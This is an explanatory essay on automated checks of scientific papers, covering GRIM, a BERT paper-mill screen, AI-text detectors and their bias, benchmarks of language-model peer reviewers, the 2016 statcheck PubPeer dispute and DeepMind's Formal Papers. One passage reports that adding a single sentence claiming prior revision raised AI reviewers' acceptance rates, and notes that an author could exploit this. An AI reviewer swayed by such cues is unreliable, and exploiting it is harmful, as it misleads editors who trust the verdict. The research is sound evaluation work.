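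Even a correct GRIM flag may be trivial. In a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, two groups of 40 had average scores of 5.67 and 5.77, and both averages fail the test. But totals of 227 and 231 would give 5.675 and 5.775, so the researchers could have got the printed figures by dropping the last digit instead of rounding up. The journal later retracted the article over concerns about its data and p-values. The flag alone would not have justified a retraction, but an innocent explanation for one flag doesn't clear the rest of a paper. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, attributes inconsistent averages mostly to carelessness and only rarely to dishonesty.

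### A screen for paper-mill language

Paper mills are businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell them to researchers who need publications. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a language model called BERT to recognise the style of these manuscripts. They trained it on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted papers that the Retraction Watch database attributes to paper mills, and of 2,202 papers they presumed genuine. The model scores each sentence by how closely it resembles paper-mill writing, then averages the scores. It flagged 261,245 (9.9 percent) of 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024.

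In two tests the model had a sensitivity of 87 percent. Its specificity was 96 percent in one test and 99 percent in the other, and that small difference matters a great deal here. Scancar and colleagues estimate that if 10 percent of cancer papers came from paper mills, about 70 percent of the flags would be right. That estimate fits the lower specificity, but with those inputs the model should have flagged about 12 percent of the papers, more than it did. It makes more sense to start from the 9.9 percent and work backwards:

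share flagged = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

| Specificity | Implied share of paper-mill papers | Precision | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 7% | 62% | about 98,000 |
| 99% | 10% | 91% | about 24,000 |

Both rows assume that the model flags ordinary papers as often as it flagged the genuine papers in the tests. To avoid including undetected fakes, the researchers drew most of those genuine papers from four prestigious journals, including *Cell*, and from Sweden, Finland and Norway, where Retraction Watch had recorded no paper-mill cancer papers. A routine but honest paper probably looks more like paper-mill work than an article in *Cell* does. The same problem would arise if someone tested an AI reviewer on the best-known alignment papers and then used it on the rest of the field.

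Other evidence supports the model. It flagged only about 1 percent of papers from the early 2000s, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1 percent of the sound papers from those years. It also flagged 72 percent of 873 papers that other researchers had reported for problems with cell lines or genetic sequences, although it had no information about those problems.

BERT may flag a genuine paper because a paper mill copied its wording. Such false alarms are hard to contest because BERT gives no reason for its score, which leaves the author with no particular mistake to explain. When GRIM flags an average, the author can reply that the scale had three questions, which makes more averages possible. Three journals now use BERT on submissions. Editors make the final decisions and never reject a paper because of the flag alone, but authors do not learn that their paper was flagged.

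Scancar and colleagues insist that a flag is not an accusation, but press coverage shows how hard it is to keep the two separate. Lacsina's article, *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge*, explains that a flag is not evidence of misconduct, but its headline puts the flagged papers next to "fake research". The article also reports that the model caught about 91 percent of known paper-mill papers. That figure was the model's overall accuracy in one test, in which it caught 87 percent of the paper-mill papers.

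### Detectors of AI-written text

Programs that detect AI-written text also judge by style. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues tested seven popular detectors on English essays. The detectors wrongly classified more than half of the essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. The essays that all seven got wrong were unusually predictable, word by word. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native essays, fewer of them were flagged, and simplifying the American essays caused more of those to be flagged.

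The leading commercial detectors have since improved greatly. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged virtually nobody in the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have played much part. Each applicant submitted five essays, so even a 1 percent false positive rate per essay would have meant flagging about 5 percent of applicants. Isley and colleagues also found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. They counted only high-confidence flags, which reduces false positives. In a smaller test, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that neither GPTZero nor its competitor Pangram made a mistake on 200 human-written texts, though with a sample that small the true error rate could be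 up to about 1.5 percent.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 free detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company. On texts from before 2023, the false positive rates ranged from zero for a detector called Binoculars to 100 percent for a simple word-prediction method. The researchers used the same cut-off for every detector, so the worst figures partly reflect a bad setting. More informatively, they also compared each manuscript before and after a human editor had improved it. Editing lowered the false positive rate of one detector from 16.7 to 7.6 percent and raised that of another from 25.2 to 31.6 percent. The author was the same in both versions, so these detectors were responding to style as well as to authorship.

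With the commercial detectors, the problem is now mostly how people interpret a correct flag. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. After the researchers had a language model improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64 percent of the new versions and GPTZero flagged 38 percent. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80 and 49 percent.

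Whether those flags are errors depends on what the detector is used for. If someone wants to know whether AI reworded the text, 64 percent is Pangram's sensitivity, and the other 36 percent are misses. If a university allows AI editing and uses the detector to find students who didn't do their own work, the same 64 percent is a false positive rate. Karr and colleagues stress the second reading and describe the edits as light, but they prompted the model to improve the writing and make it sound more human, which is more than a grammar check.

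### Whether some groups get more false flags

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups of authors. Statcheck's false flags disproportionately affect researchers who correct their p-values, as Schmidt did, and GRIM's can only affect people who use small samples or report few decimals. These groups can be predicted from the checkers' rules. For programs that judge by style, the differences have to be measured, using texts from every group that are known to be genuine.

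*The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general forums. A detector flagged 1.9 percent of the posts by probably autistic writers as AI-generated, and 1.5 percent of the others. With all posts cut to 300 words, the rates were 1.7 and 1.2 percent. The gap is statistically significant but amounts to four or five posts in a thousand. The detector dates from 2019, so the result doesn't show how current detectors classify autistic people's writing.

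Differences in flag rates are easy to misread. Pangram flagged 27 percent of the recent theology abstracts that Karr and colleagues tested and 2 percent of the recent chemistry abstracts. Theologians may use AI more, or their own writing may look more like AI's. Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which suggests that greater AI use explains at least part of the difference.

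The same question matters more for the cancer screen, which flagged 36 percent of papers from China, 20 percent of those from Iran and 2 percent of those from the United States. The differences may exist simply because paper mills sell more in some countries. Since the screen flagged so few American papers, it wrongly flags at most about 2 percent of the sound ones, but the 36 percent it flagged from China could include a great many sound papers.

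Even if the model treated papers from both countries equally, its flags would be less reliable on American papers. With a specificity of 99 percent in both countries, about half of the flags on American papers would be false, compared with about 2 percent of those on Chinese papers. An editor should therefore be more sceptical of a flag on an American paper, provided that specificity is the same for both countries.

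The model's false positive rate for ordinary Chinese cancer researchers is unknown. Scancar and colleagues argue that it does not over-flag Chinese authors, because they found few false positives and because 90 percent of the paper-mill papers it missed came from China, compared with 47 percent of all the test papers. Neither point is convincing. The tests included few ordinary genuine papers from China, so the model had little chance to flag one wrongly. And about half of the test papers were genuine, mostly from other countries. If nearly all the Chinese test papers came from paper mills, they made up around 90 percent of the paper-mill papers, and around 90 percent of the papers an unbiased model missed would also have been Chinese. The researchers did try to reduce the problem by training the model on 600 highly cited Taiwanese papers and 101 Chinese ones from the four prestigious journals.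 They suggest that future work should verify a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers by hand, which is needed to estimate the false positive rate.

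## What language-model reviewers catch, miss and get wrong

An AI reviewer can look for faults that no fixed rule covers, such as a proof that skips a case, a citation that misreports its source or a method that a paper describes in two incompatible ways. But its own mistakes are harder to predict, because authors have no rule for working out which sound passages it will object to. With statcheck, anyone who knows the rule can work out that it will flag a p-value that was correctly multiplied to account for multiple tests.

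### From a paper to a list of faults

The simplest AI reviewer is a language model given a paper and a one-sentence request for a referee report. More elaborate systems divide the work among several models and try to verify suspected faults before reporting them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) describe one they built, Skepthical, which examines a paper in four ways at once.

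For general faults, models from Anthropic and Google each read the whole paper with the same checklist, and an OpenAI model merges the faults they list and removes duplicates. For mathematics, one model extracts the central equations and plans a test for each, and a second model checks that the test matches what the paper says. Algebra software then checks whether the equations hold, partly by substituting random numbers, and whether their units agree. For numbers, two models independently list statements such as table totals and percentages. Ordinary code sets aside any statement that only one model found and does the arithmetic on the rest. For citations, a model picks up to ten important claims that rest on other papers, plus a few that look suspicious, and another model reads each cited paper to check whether it supports the claim. A review takes about 24 minutes and costs $2.41.

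The numerical part resembles Pleunes's script, in which a language model does the reading and code does the calculation. It also has statcheck's main weakness, because it can't check a statement that the models don't extract. Zubeldia and colleagues looked at which part of Skepthical had found each error in a test on astrophysics papers. The numerical and citation audits failed mostly because the models had never selected the relevant statement. The mathematics audit identified only seven of the 31 mathematical errors the system found, and models that simply read the paper found most of the others. The algebra software therefore detected fewer errors than the design suggests, though a flag that comes with a calculation is still easier to trust.

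### Planting errors to measure sensitivity

Most recent tests measure sensitivity by planting errors. Zubeldia and colleagues took 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and had a language model make three altered copies of each. Each copy had one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind, except that one paper had too few equations to alter, which left 357 errors instead of 360. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. In one paper, a new method was about 200 times faster than the old one and cut a calculation from 13 hours to 4 minutes. The altered copy changed the 4 minutes to 6. In another paper, 14 dwarf galaxies became 140 in the abstract.

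The table shows what percentage of the planted errors five of the twelve tested reviewers caught, first for astrophysics and then for machine learning. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used the model Claude Opus 4.7 and could run programs and download papers. The long prompt is nearly 6,000 words of instructions taken from Skepthical.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
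|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60 / 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |

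The choice of model made the largest difference. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60 percent of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12 percent. Two small open models that other researchers had trained for reviewing caught less than 3 percent, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on. Readers therefore can't judge how reliable an AI review is unless they know which model did it.

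The prompt mattered nearly as much for the weaker models. Claude Code caught 29 percent of the astrophysics errors with the one-sentence prompt and 61 percent with the long one, using the same model and tools. It only read the papers and replied when given the short prompt, but with the long one it also wrote and ran 21 programs to check the papers' claims.

Even then, Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical has to download cited papers, and it caught 47 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other reviewer caught more than 27 percent. It had no such lead in machine learning, partly because more of the errors there could be caught with general knowledge of the field, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper. There were 14 such errors out of 45 in machine learning and four out of 45 in astrophysics. The models also seemed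 more familiar with the machine-learning literature. An alignment paper that builds on work from the past few months would presumably be more like the astrophysics papers, since the model cannot have learned about that work in training.

More obvious errors were mostly easier to catch. But among general errors in machine-learning papers, the capable reviewers caught 81 percent of the "blatant" ones and more of the "subtle" ones (71 percent) than the "clear" ones (45 percent). The subtle errors were typos and similar slips, while the clear ones included methods that contradicted the results and references to evidence that appeared nowhere in the paper. Someone auditing a safety claim would care more about catching the clear errors.

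### How far scores have risen

In 2025, language-model reviewers barely worked. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a test containing 83 published papers with 91 real errors, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 percent of the errors, and only 6.1 percent of its flags were correct. The other models scored close to zero. Across eight runs, each model rarely found the same errors again.

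Later in 2025, *To Err Is Human* tested a reviewer based on GPT-5, which caught 60 percent of 90 planted errors. GPT-5.5 has since caught 81 percent in machine-learning papers, as the table shows. Reviews have also become more repeatable. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) ran general-purpose models three times on the same papers, and the extra runs found no more planted errors.

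These figures come from different tests, and the test can matter as much as the model. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, also tested GPT-5 on machine-learning papers, within weeks of *To Err Is Human*. They had two language models alter recent conference papers so that a central claim no longer held, and discarded trivial or superficial edits. That left 713 altered papers, some of them versions of the same original. GPT-5 located the error in 39.1 percent of them when it could name ten suspicious passages, and in 19.2 percent when it could name three. It had scored 60 percent on the planted errors in *To Err Is Human*, but those included miscalculations and wrong cross-references, which are easier to find than a flaw worked carefully into an argument. Models have clearly improved since SPOT, but the difference between 21 and 81 doesn't measure by how much.

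### Pooling reviewers

If different models miss different errors, combining their lists should help. Litvak tested this on ten psychology papers with ten planted errors each. The first set of errors was too easy, so Litvak made it harder, partly by deleting information instead of inserting mistakes. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the general-purpose models caught 91, and adding two commercial tools raised the total to 93.

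Pooling also multiplies the number of comments someone has to check. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors. The eleven systems in Litvak's results made 3,641 comments in total, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many of those comments were right.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For one of them, Litvak removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about having reported all measures and exclusions. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried several analyses and reported only the one that gave the result they wanted.

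These shared misses are too common to be chance. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and pooling their findings would almost certainly have caught all 100. Adding reviewers helps catch errors that some of them can find, but not a kind of error that none of them looks for, such as the omission of an unfavourable test result from an alignment paper.

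*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, makes AI reviewers look even more alike. When the study paired criticisms from two different AI reviewers of the same paper, about 21 percent of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3 percent for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers could make only five criticisms each, which probably pushed them towards the same obvious targets, whereas Litvak's systems had no such limit. Both results can hold, because models differ enough for a second one to be worth running even though a panel of three models is much less varied than a panel of three people.

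About a quarter of the criticisms from a single AI reviewer were ones the human reviewers hadn't raised, and experts judged 82 percent of those to be correct.

### How many flags are right

Two of these studies had people check the flags. In *To Err Is Human*, one GPT-5 call listed objective mistakes in a paper, such as wrong formulas and calculations, and a second call tried to remove false positives. The researchers then examined 316 flags from 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2 percent. They were judging their own tool, but many of their examples are easy to verify. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. Another relied on an invalid step in probability theory, which undermined three of its four main theoretical results.

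The false flags had mundane causes. PDF-to-text software dropped a square root from a correct formula, and the model flagged the formula as wrong. Another paper properly defined Z as a list of probabilities, but the model flagged it because researchers usually use the letter for something else. Text conversion errors also affect Statcheck, but it usually overlooks the affected result, whereas a language model may report it as an error.

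Kim and colleagues had 45 outside scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms by human and AI reviewers. On the average paper, the scientists judged 86 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, 84 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's and 82 percent of Gemini 3.0 Pro's. The figure was 92 percent for the paper's best human reviewer and 79 percent for its worst. The scientists also rated whether each criticism was significant and supported by enough evidence. Sixty percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three criteria, compared with 48 percent of the best human reviewer's.

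That comparison may favor the AI reviewers, because a reviewer limited to five criticisms will tend to choose the strongest. The human reviewers made nearly nine on average, including minor ones that authors expect to receive. Kim and colleagues instead describe the limit as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers.

The experts' most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that an AI reviewer did not know the norms of the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but called the criticism irrelevant because CERN keeps such material internal and nobody expects authors to release it. In 37 other comments, experts noted that the AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air pollution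 ignored a known bias in climate models, although the methods section contained an equation that corrected for it.

Litvak's results show the opposite failure, in which information really was missing and no system noticed. AI reviewers are therefore unreliable both when they report that a paper leaves something out and when they report no omission. A false report of an omission is easy to refute, because the author only has to point to the page where the information appears.

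Experts were most impressed when an AI reviewer compared a paper's code with its text, which one expert admitted rarely having time to do.

#### False flags as a share of all flags

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their reviewers on unaltered copies of the 30 papers. Apart from the two small open models, most systems had what the researchers call a false-positive rate below 10 percent. This is the share of a reviewer's flags that the judges found clearly false, so it reflects precision rather than specificity. Ambiguous flags don't count as false, which lowers the rates somewhat.

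The share of a reviewer's flags that are false can rise even when the number of false flags falls. On machine-learning papers, switching GPT-5.5 from the one-sentence prompt to the long one reduced its false flags from 12 to 9. But its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9 to 13 percent. Authors would receive fewer false flags but have slightly less reason to trust any given flag.

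The choice of prompt also involves a trade-off that a test of sensitivity alone would hide. The researchers tried a medium prompt of 471 words, which briefly explained the four kinds of error to look for. These are GPT-5.5's results with each prompt:

| Prompt | Errors caught, astrophysics | False share of flags | Errors caught, machine learning | False share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 60% | 9% | 64% | 9% |
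| Medium | 69% | 17% | 76% | 21% |
| Long | 61% | 3% | 81% | 13% |

In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 with the medium prompt caught almost as many errors as the whole Skepthical system, which caught 71 percent. But 17 percent of GPT-5.5's flags were false, compared with 3 percent of Skepthical's. If someone has to investigate every flag, Skepthical's lower false-flag rate may be worth the extra two dollars it costs.

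Mathematical flags were by far the least reliable. Excluding those from the small open models, the judges found 30 percent of mathematical flags false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning, compared with 3 percent of general flags. However, the mathematical flags were checked by Skepthical's own mathematics module, which had identified only seven of 31 errors, so some of the flags it rejected may have been correct.

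#### Flags that come with a proof

Mathematicians have had better results using AI on their own literature, probably because they asked for a different kind of flag. In the study that Gehrunger described in Proofs and Prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from mathematics preprints and searched for explicit counterexamples, which are specific cases in which a theorem fails. A person can often check a counterexample without following the model's reasoning. Castillo-Ramirez estimates that this takes a few minutes, compared with weeks to certify every proof in a paper.

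Searching for counterexamples improves precision but misses some errors. If a theorem is true but its published proof is wrong, there is no counterexample to find. Castillo-Ramirez's own Theorem 17 seems to be such a case, because the AI that flagged its proof reported that the theorem still appeared to hold. A search for counterexamples would probably have missed the error in the proof.

The fall in the error rate that Gehrunger reported is also hard to interpret. At the rate for earlier papers, about eight of the 137 papers from August and September 2026 should have had a major error, but the search found only two. It found no counterexample at all in 61 percent of the 137. Gehrunger thinks that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, which would mean the papers had improved. But Gehrunger adds that errors in AI-generated arguments may be harder for a model to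 detect, which would mean the search missed more of them. The two effects can also combine if authors and auditors use similar models, since the errors left for the audit are then mostly the ones those models miss.

### Planted errors, real errors and AI judges

Xi and colleagues give good reasons for planting errors. When an error is planted, everyone knows what the reviewer should find. Retraction notices, by contrast, often don't specify what was wrong, comments on PubPeer can be based on misunderstandings, and experts take a long time to sort out either.

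A planted error usually changes one passage and leaves the rest of the paper intact, so a reviewer can often find it by noticing a contradiction, such as an abstract that gives 140 galaxies and a table that lists 14. Someone who makes a real mistake tends to believe it and carry it through the whole paper, so there may be no contradiction. The flags in *To Err Is Human* show that AI reviewers can find mistakes of this sort too, but not what share of them the reviewers find. The share of planted errors they catch is a doubtful estimate of that.

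The problem affects any estimate of how common errors are. The reviewer in *To Err Is Human* flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in a sample of 2,500. If 83.2 percent of those flags were right and the reviewer caught 60 percent of all mistakes, the true average would be 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or about 6.5. If it caught only 30 percent, the average would be about 13. Litvak suggests making this correction separately for each type of error, but points out that it doesn't work for types that no system catches, because zero flags multiplied by any number is still zero.

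Language models also do much of the grading in these tests. In Zubeldia and colleagues' study, three models from different companies voted on whether a review had identified each planted error. They were unanimous 93.5 percent of the time and showed no tendency to favour reviewers from their own company. One of the researchers also graded the reviews of one paper without seeing the votes and agreed with the models in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the models had credited a reviewer with finding an error that the researcher thought it had missed. One paper is a small sample for validating the grading, but the task is simple because the models are told what the error is.

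It is much harder to tell whether a flag on an unaltered paper is false, because there is no answer key. Correlations between the models' votes ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 on general flags, compared with at least 0.90 on planted errors, and no human checked the results. The study's detection rates are therefore more trustworthy than its false-positive rates.

Experts also struggle with this task. When two of Kim and colleagues' scientists rated the same criticism, they disagreed 14 percent of the time about whether it was correct, about as often as the scientists rejected one of GPT-5.2's criticisms. Kim and colleagues also tried models as judges, and Claude Opus 4.7 matched the experts' ratings of correctness 88 percent of the time, about as often as the experts matched each other. But this agreement rate hardly measures whether a judge can pick out the incorrect criticisms, which is what an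 adjudicator needs to do. Most of the criticisms were correct, so a judge that approved every one would have scored above 80 percent.

### Verdicts that change with one sentence

If an AI reviewer is asked for an overall verdict as well as a list of faults, small changes to the prompt can change the verdict. Torres (2026), in *No. 034* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, summarises an experiment in which Bastien Le Guellec and Su Hwan Kim asked four models to judge 200 published papers. Adding one sentence to tell the models that the manuscript had already been through a round of revision raised the overall acceptance rate from 4 to 18 percent.

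The papers were the same, so the models were responding to a cue about what usually happens at that stage of review. Human editors also accept more papers after revision, but they can compare the new version with the old one. An author who wanted a better verdict could add such a sentence.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted 15.5 percent of the papers with the first prompt and 68.5 percent with the second. If all four models judged every paper, that accounts for nearly all of the overall rise, and the other three rejected almost everything with either prompt. Neither behaviour helps much in deciding which papers are sound. An author learns little from a rejection if the model rejects nearly every published paper. Gemini was not judging the papers' contents if one sentence changed its verdict on about half of them.

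## Posting automated findings in public

A false flag that only the author sees wastes some time. If the flag is public, the author may also have to defend the paper, and people who saw the flag may never see the reply. Those who publish flags in bulk have handled this risk in very different ways.

### Reports on 50,000 psychology papers

In August 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a PhD student at Tilburg University, used statcheck to recalculate about 688,000 results in 50,845 psychology papers. He posted a report on each paper to PubPeer, whether or not statcheck had found an error, and PubPeer emailed the authors. Retraction Watch's *Here’s why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries* described the project as one of the biggest efforts yet to review papers after publication.

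Hartgerink first planned to use the results as a baseline for his doctoral research on anomalies in data. He posted them because he thought readers would benefit and authors could fix their mistakes. He also defended the reports that listed no errors, arguing that reviewers of published work mostly attack papers and seldom endorse sound ones. But a report of no errors was a weaker endorsement than it appeared, because statcheck fails to detect roughly 40 percent of the results in a typical psychology paper.

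Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford who generally supported such checks, had two papers among the first batch. She was annoyed to get an email about a PubPeer discussion of one of them and then find a comment reporting zero errors. In the other, statcheck had flagged two results. Bishop agreed that this paper needed correcting because a degree of freedom was missing, but she thought the p-values were right.

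She told Retraction Watch that she would accept the process if the program were right 99 percent of the time, but not 90 percent, because so many people would have to check their papers for nothing. In the developers' earlier study, about half of the papers had at least one inconsistency. If the proportion was the same here, and an author spent half an hour on each flagged paper, the reports created nearly 13,000 hours of work.

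Hartgerink agreed that statcheck was not definitive and that someone should always check its flags by hand. He left this to authors and readers, after the flags were public. Some authors replied on PubPeer that their results were correct, and he acknowledged that the program seemed to have made mistakes.

He couldn't have checked every flag himself, but he could have checked a sample, as Bishop suggested to Motherboard. Bishop also wanted the project to focus on errors that change a paper's conclusions. A commenter on Retraction Watch proposed releasing the reports in stages, starting with 1,000 papers and quadrupling the number each time, since rare bugs only show up in large batches. Under that plan, a bug that affected one paper in 300 would probably have been found after about three authors had received a false flag.

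### The German Psychological Society's letter and the replies

The best-known objection came on 20 October, in the German Psychological Society's *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016). The society's board complained that Hartgerink had screened papers without the authors' knowledge and posted the results without giving them a chance to verify or comment first. It also worried that incorrect PubPeer entries would be hard to remove. To show that this mattered, it cited Schmidt's finding that statcheck mishandles corrected p-values.

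The board wanted authors to see a flag before the public did, and wanted false positives removed at once. It also demanded that nobody use statcheck, even in scientific articles, until its false positive and false negative rates were known. This demand went well beyond the dispute over PubPeer, since it would have stopped the developers from using statcheck to estimate how common errors are. A tool can be accurate enough for such estimates and still be too unreliable for public reports on individuals.

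Five days later, statcheck's developers replied in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (Nuijten, Hartgerink, van Assen and colleagues, 2016) that they had already compared the program's results with manual checks. They were right that the program's error rates were not simply unknown, though the comparison was small and left out the results statcheck couldn't read. They also stressed that the PubPeer project was Hartgerink's own and separate from their study of how common errors are. This was accurate, but Hartgerink had co-written that study and signed the reply, so outsiders understandably missed the distinction.

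Their most interesting argument was that writing to authors privately about errors in earlier projects had not led to any documented corrections. If authors ignore private messages, a rule that errors may be reported only to them leaves the published record uncorrected. But this doesn't show that the public has to hear at the same time as the authors. Hartgerink could have emailed the authors, waited a few weeks and then posted the reports along with any replies.

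Two days later, Hartgerink (2016) wrote in his *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* that he was rescanning the papers with statcheck 1.2.2 instead of 1.0.1. The old version had misread results labelled "t2" as χ² tests in 151 papers, about 0.3 percent of the total. He planned to post new reports that corrected these false positives. The society had asked for removal instead, and readers of a new report would have to notice for themselves that it replaced an old one. The new version also could not handle corrected p-values, so the rescan could not clear most of the false flags that Schmidt had complained about.

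As an example of the project's benefits, Hartgerink cited a paper whose authors checked the report on their work and found that they had printed the wrong degrees of freedom and made a typographical error. One of them called the report a "great service". Nobody gave a count of how many reports had led to corrections, which would have been the natural figure to compare with the developers' private letters.

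### Whether the reports shamed anyone

The reports listed results alongside recalculated p-values and contained no accusations. The developers had said publicly that they wanted to help researchers avoid mistakes, not embarrass them.

However, both the site where the reports appeared and the person who posted them were associated with detecting fraud. Motherboard described PubPeer as a community known for investigating scientific fraud, and one researcher it quoted compared statcheck to plagiarism software. Hartgerink was also developing methods to detect fabricated data. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Questioning statistics*, he had studied under Diederik Stapel, a social psychologist whom Tilburg dismissed in 2011 for falsifying data in dozens of papers. An author who knew this could easily have read the email as a sign of suspicion.

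Posting a report on every paper should have weakened that impression, because having an entry no longer meant anything. Some commenters on Retraction Watch likewise objected that if 50,000 papers have an entry, readers stop paying attention, and researchers who wrote truly bad papers can escape notice.

Many authors seem to have taken the audit calmly. Within days of the first reports, Motherboard found that scientists were taking it "pretty well so far". Jennifer Tackett, a psychologist at Northwestern University, posted her clean report on Twitter and asked whether she could frame it. She said all work contains errors and anyone was free to analyse her published work. This evidence is thin because it is early and people with clean reports had the most reason to share them. Mathias Kauff, a German psychologist whose paper did have inconsistencies, said he felt "a bit frightened and exposed".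 He attributed the inconsistencies to rounding that did not affect his conclusions.

The reports also appeared during a wider argument about criticism in psychology. That autumn Susan Fiske, a Princeton professor and former president of the Association for Psychological Science, attacked people who police other researchers' data uninvited. Pesquisa FAPESP quotes her as calling this "a new kind of harassment", and a draft of her column for the association's magazine used the phrase "methodological terrorism". She was criticizing much more than statcheck, so the column is better evidence about the mood among senior psychologists than about the PubPeer reports.

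Lasting harm is harder to establish. The German Psychological Society asserted that once someone has publicly flagged a paper, the damage to the researcher's reputation is done, but it named nobody whose reputation had suffered. Kauff's reaction is evidence of distress, and Schmidt's 30 false flags are evidence of wasted time. To show lasting damage, someone would have to compare what later happened to wrongly flagged researchers, for example in citations or hiring, with what happened to similar researchers whose reports were clean. Neither side in the 2016 exchange made this comparison. The society could have made its case without one, because the alarm and the extra work were real and Hartgerink could have avoided much of both by writing to the authors first.

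### Google DeepMind's Formal Papers

A much more capable tool raised the same problem ten years later. In December 2026, Google DeepMind released Formal Papers, a collection of mathematics and computer science papers that its Gemini 4 model had translated into Lean. Lean is a programming language for mathematics, and its software can check every step of a proof. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026), the first parts went online on 2 December and a shared library of definitions followed two days later.

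Noles reports in *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code* that 1,109 of the 27,939 papers (4.0 percent) have a section headed "Refuted Key Results". The share is 2.1 percent for mathematics and 5.9 percent for computer science. Root.cz's Czech report, *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, puts the total at about 25,000 papers and reports that 75 percent have notes on differences in wording and other minor objections.

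When Gemini could not prove a statement it had translated, it sometimes looked for a counterexample instead and had Lean check it, which is how the refutations arose. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 noticed two labels in the data files that accompany the papers (*倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史*, 2026). "Agent-reviewed" means that an AI agent had reviewed the entry, and "not-contacted" means that nobody had yet contacted the paper's authors. Hartgerink, by contrast, had arranged for authors to get an email.

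Google DeepMind warns on the project's page, *Formal Papers*, that the collection is experimental and that a human still has to verify whether the Lean statements match the originals. It adds in the documentation that a mismatch does not prove the paper wrong, since it may come from an unstated assumption, a convention of the field or a mistake in the translation. But DeepMind also made the refutations easy to count, and Noles reports that the number 1,109 is what went viral.

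The flags vary a lot in seriousness. In a paper on Bayesian learning, several theorems relied on the assumption that a loss function reaches its minimum. Gemini produced a counterexample, a loss that shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, then added the missing condition and proved the corrected theorems. Root.cz describes two cases that look more serious. In a 2025 article about ergodic theorems, which concern long-run averages, Gemini flagged the claim that certain averages approach one, because their real part stays at one half. It proposed a repair for that claim, but not for several other problems it reported. A 2026 conference paper on computational complexity adds a rule to a proof system to make it more powerful. Gemini flagged the rule as already following from the old ones, which would undermine three claims, and offered no repair.

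At least one author has welcomed a flag. A computer scientist whose 2018 paper is in the collection wrote that the entry had identified a faulty step in the proof of a lemma, along with an easy fix. The mistake was obvious in hindsight, but the referees had missed it, probably because the lemma was true. He had reservations about the quality of the Lean code but thought the project was undeniably useful. He is only one author who chose to respond, and the flag was easy to accept because his result still held.

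Nobody has yet published the precision of the 1,109 refutations. Even if all of them were false, DeepMind would have wrongly flagged only about 4 percent of sound papers this way, so specificity is at least 96 percent. As with other checkers, specificity alone doesn't determine whether most of the flags are right.

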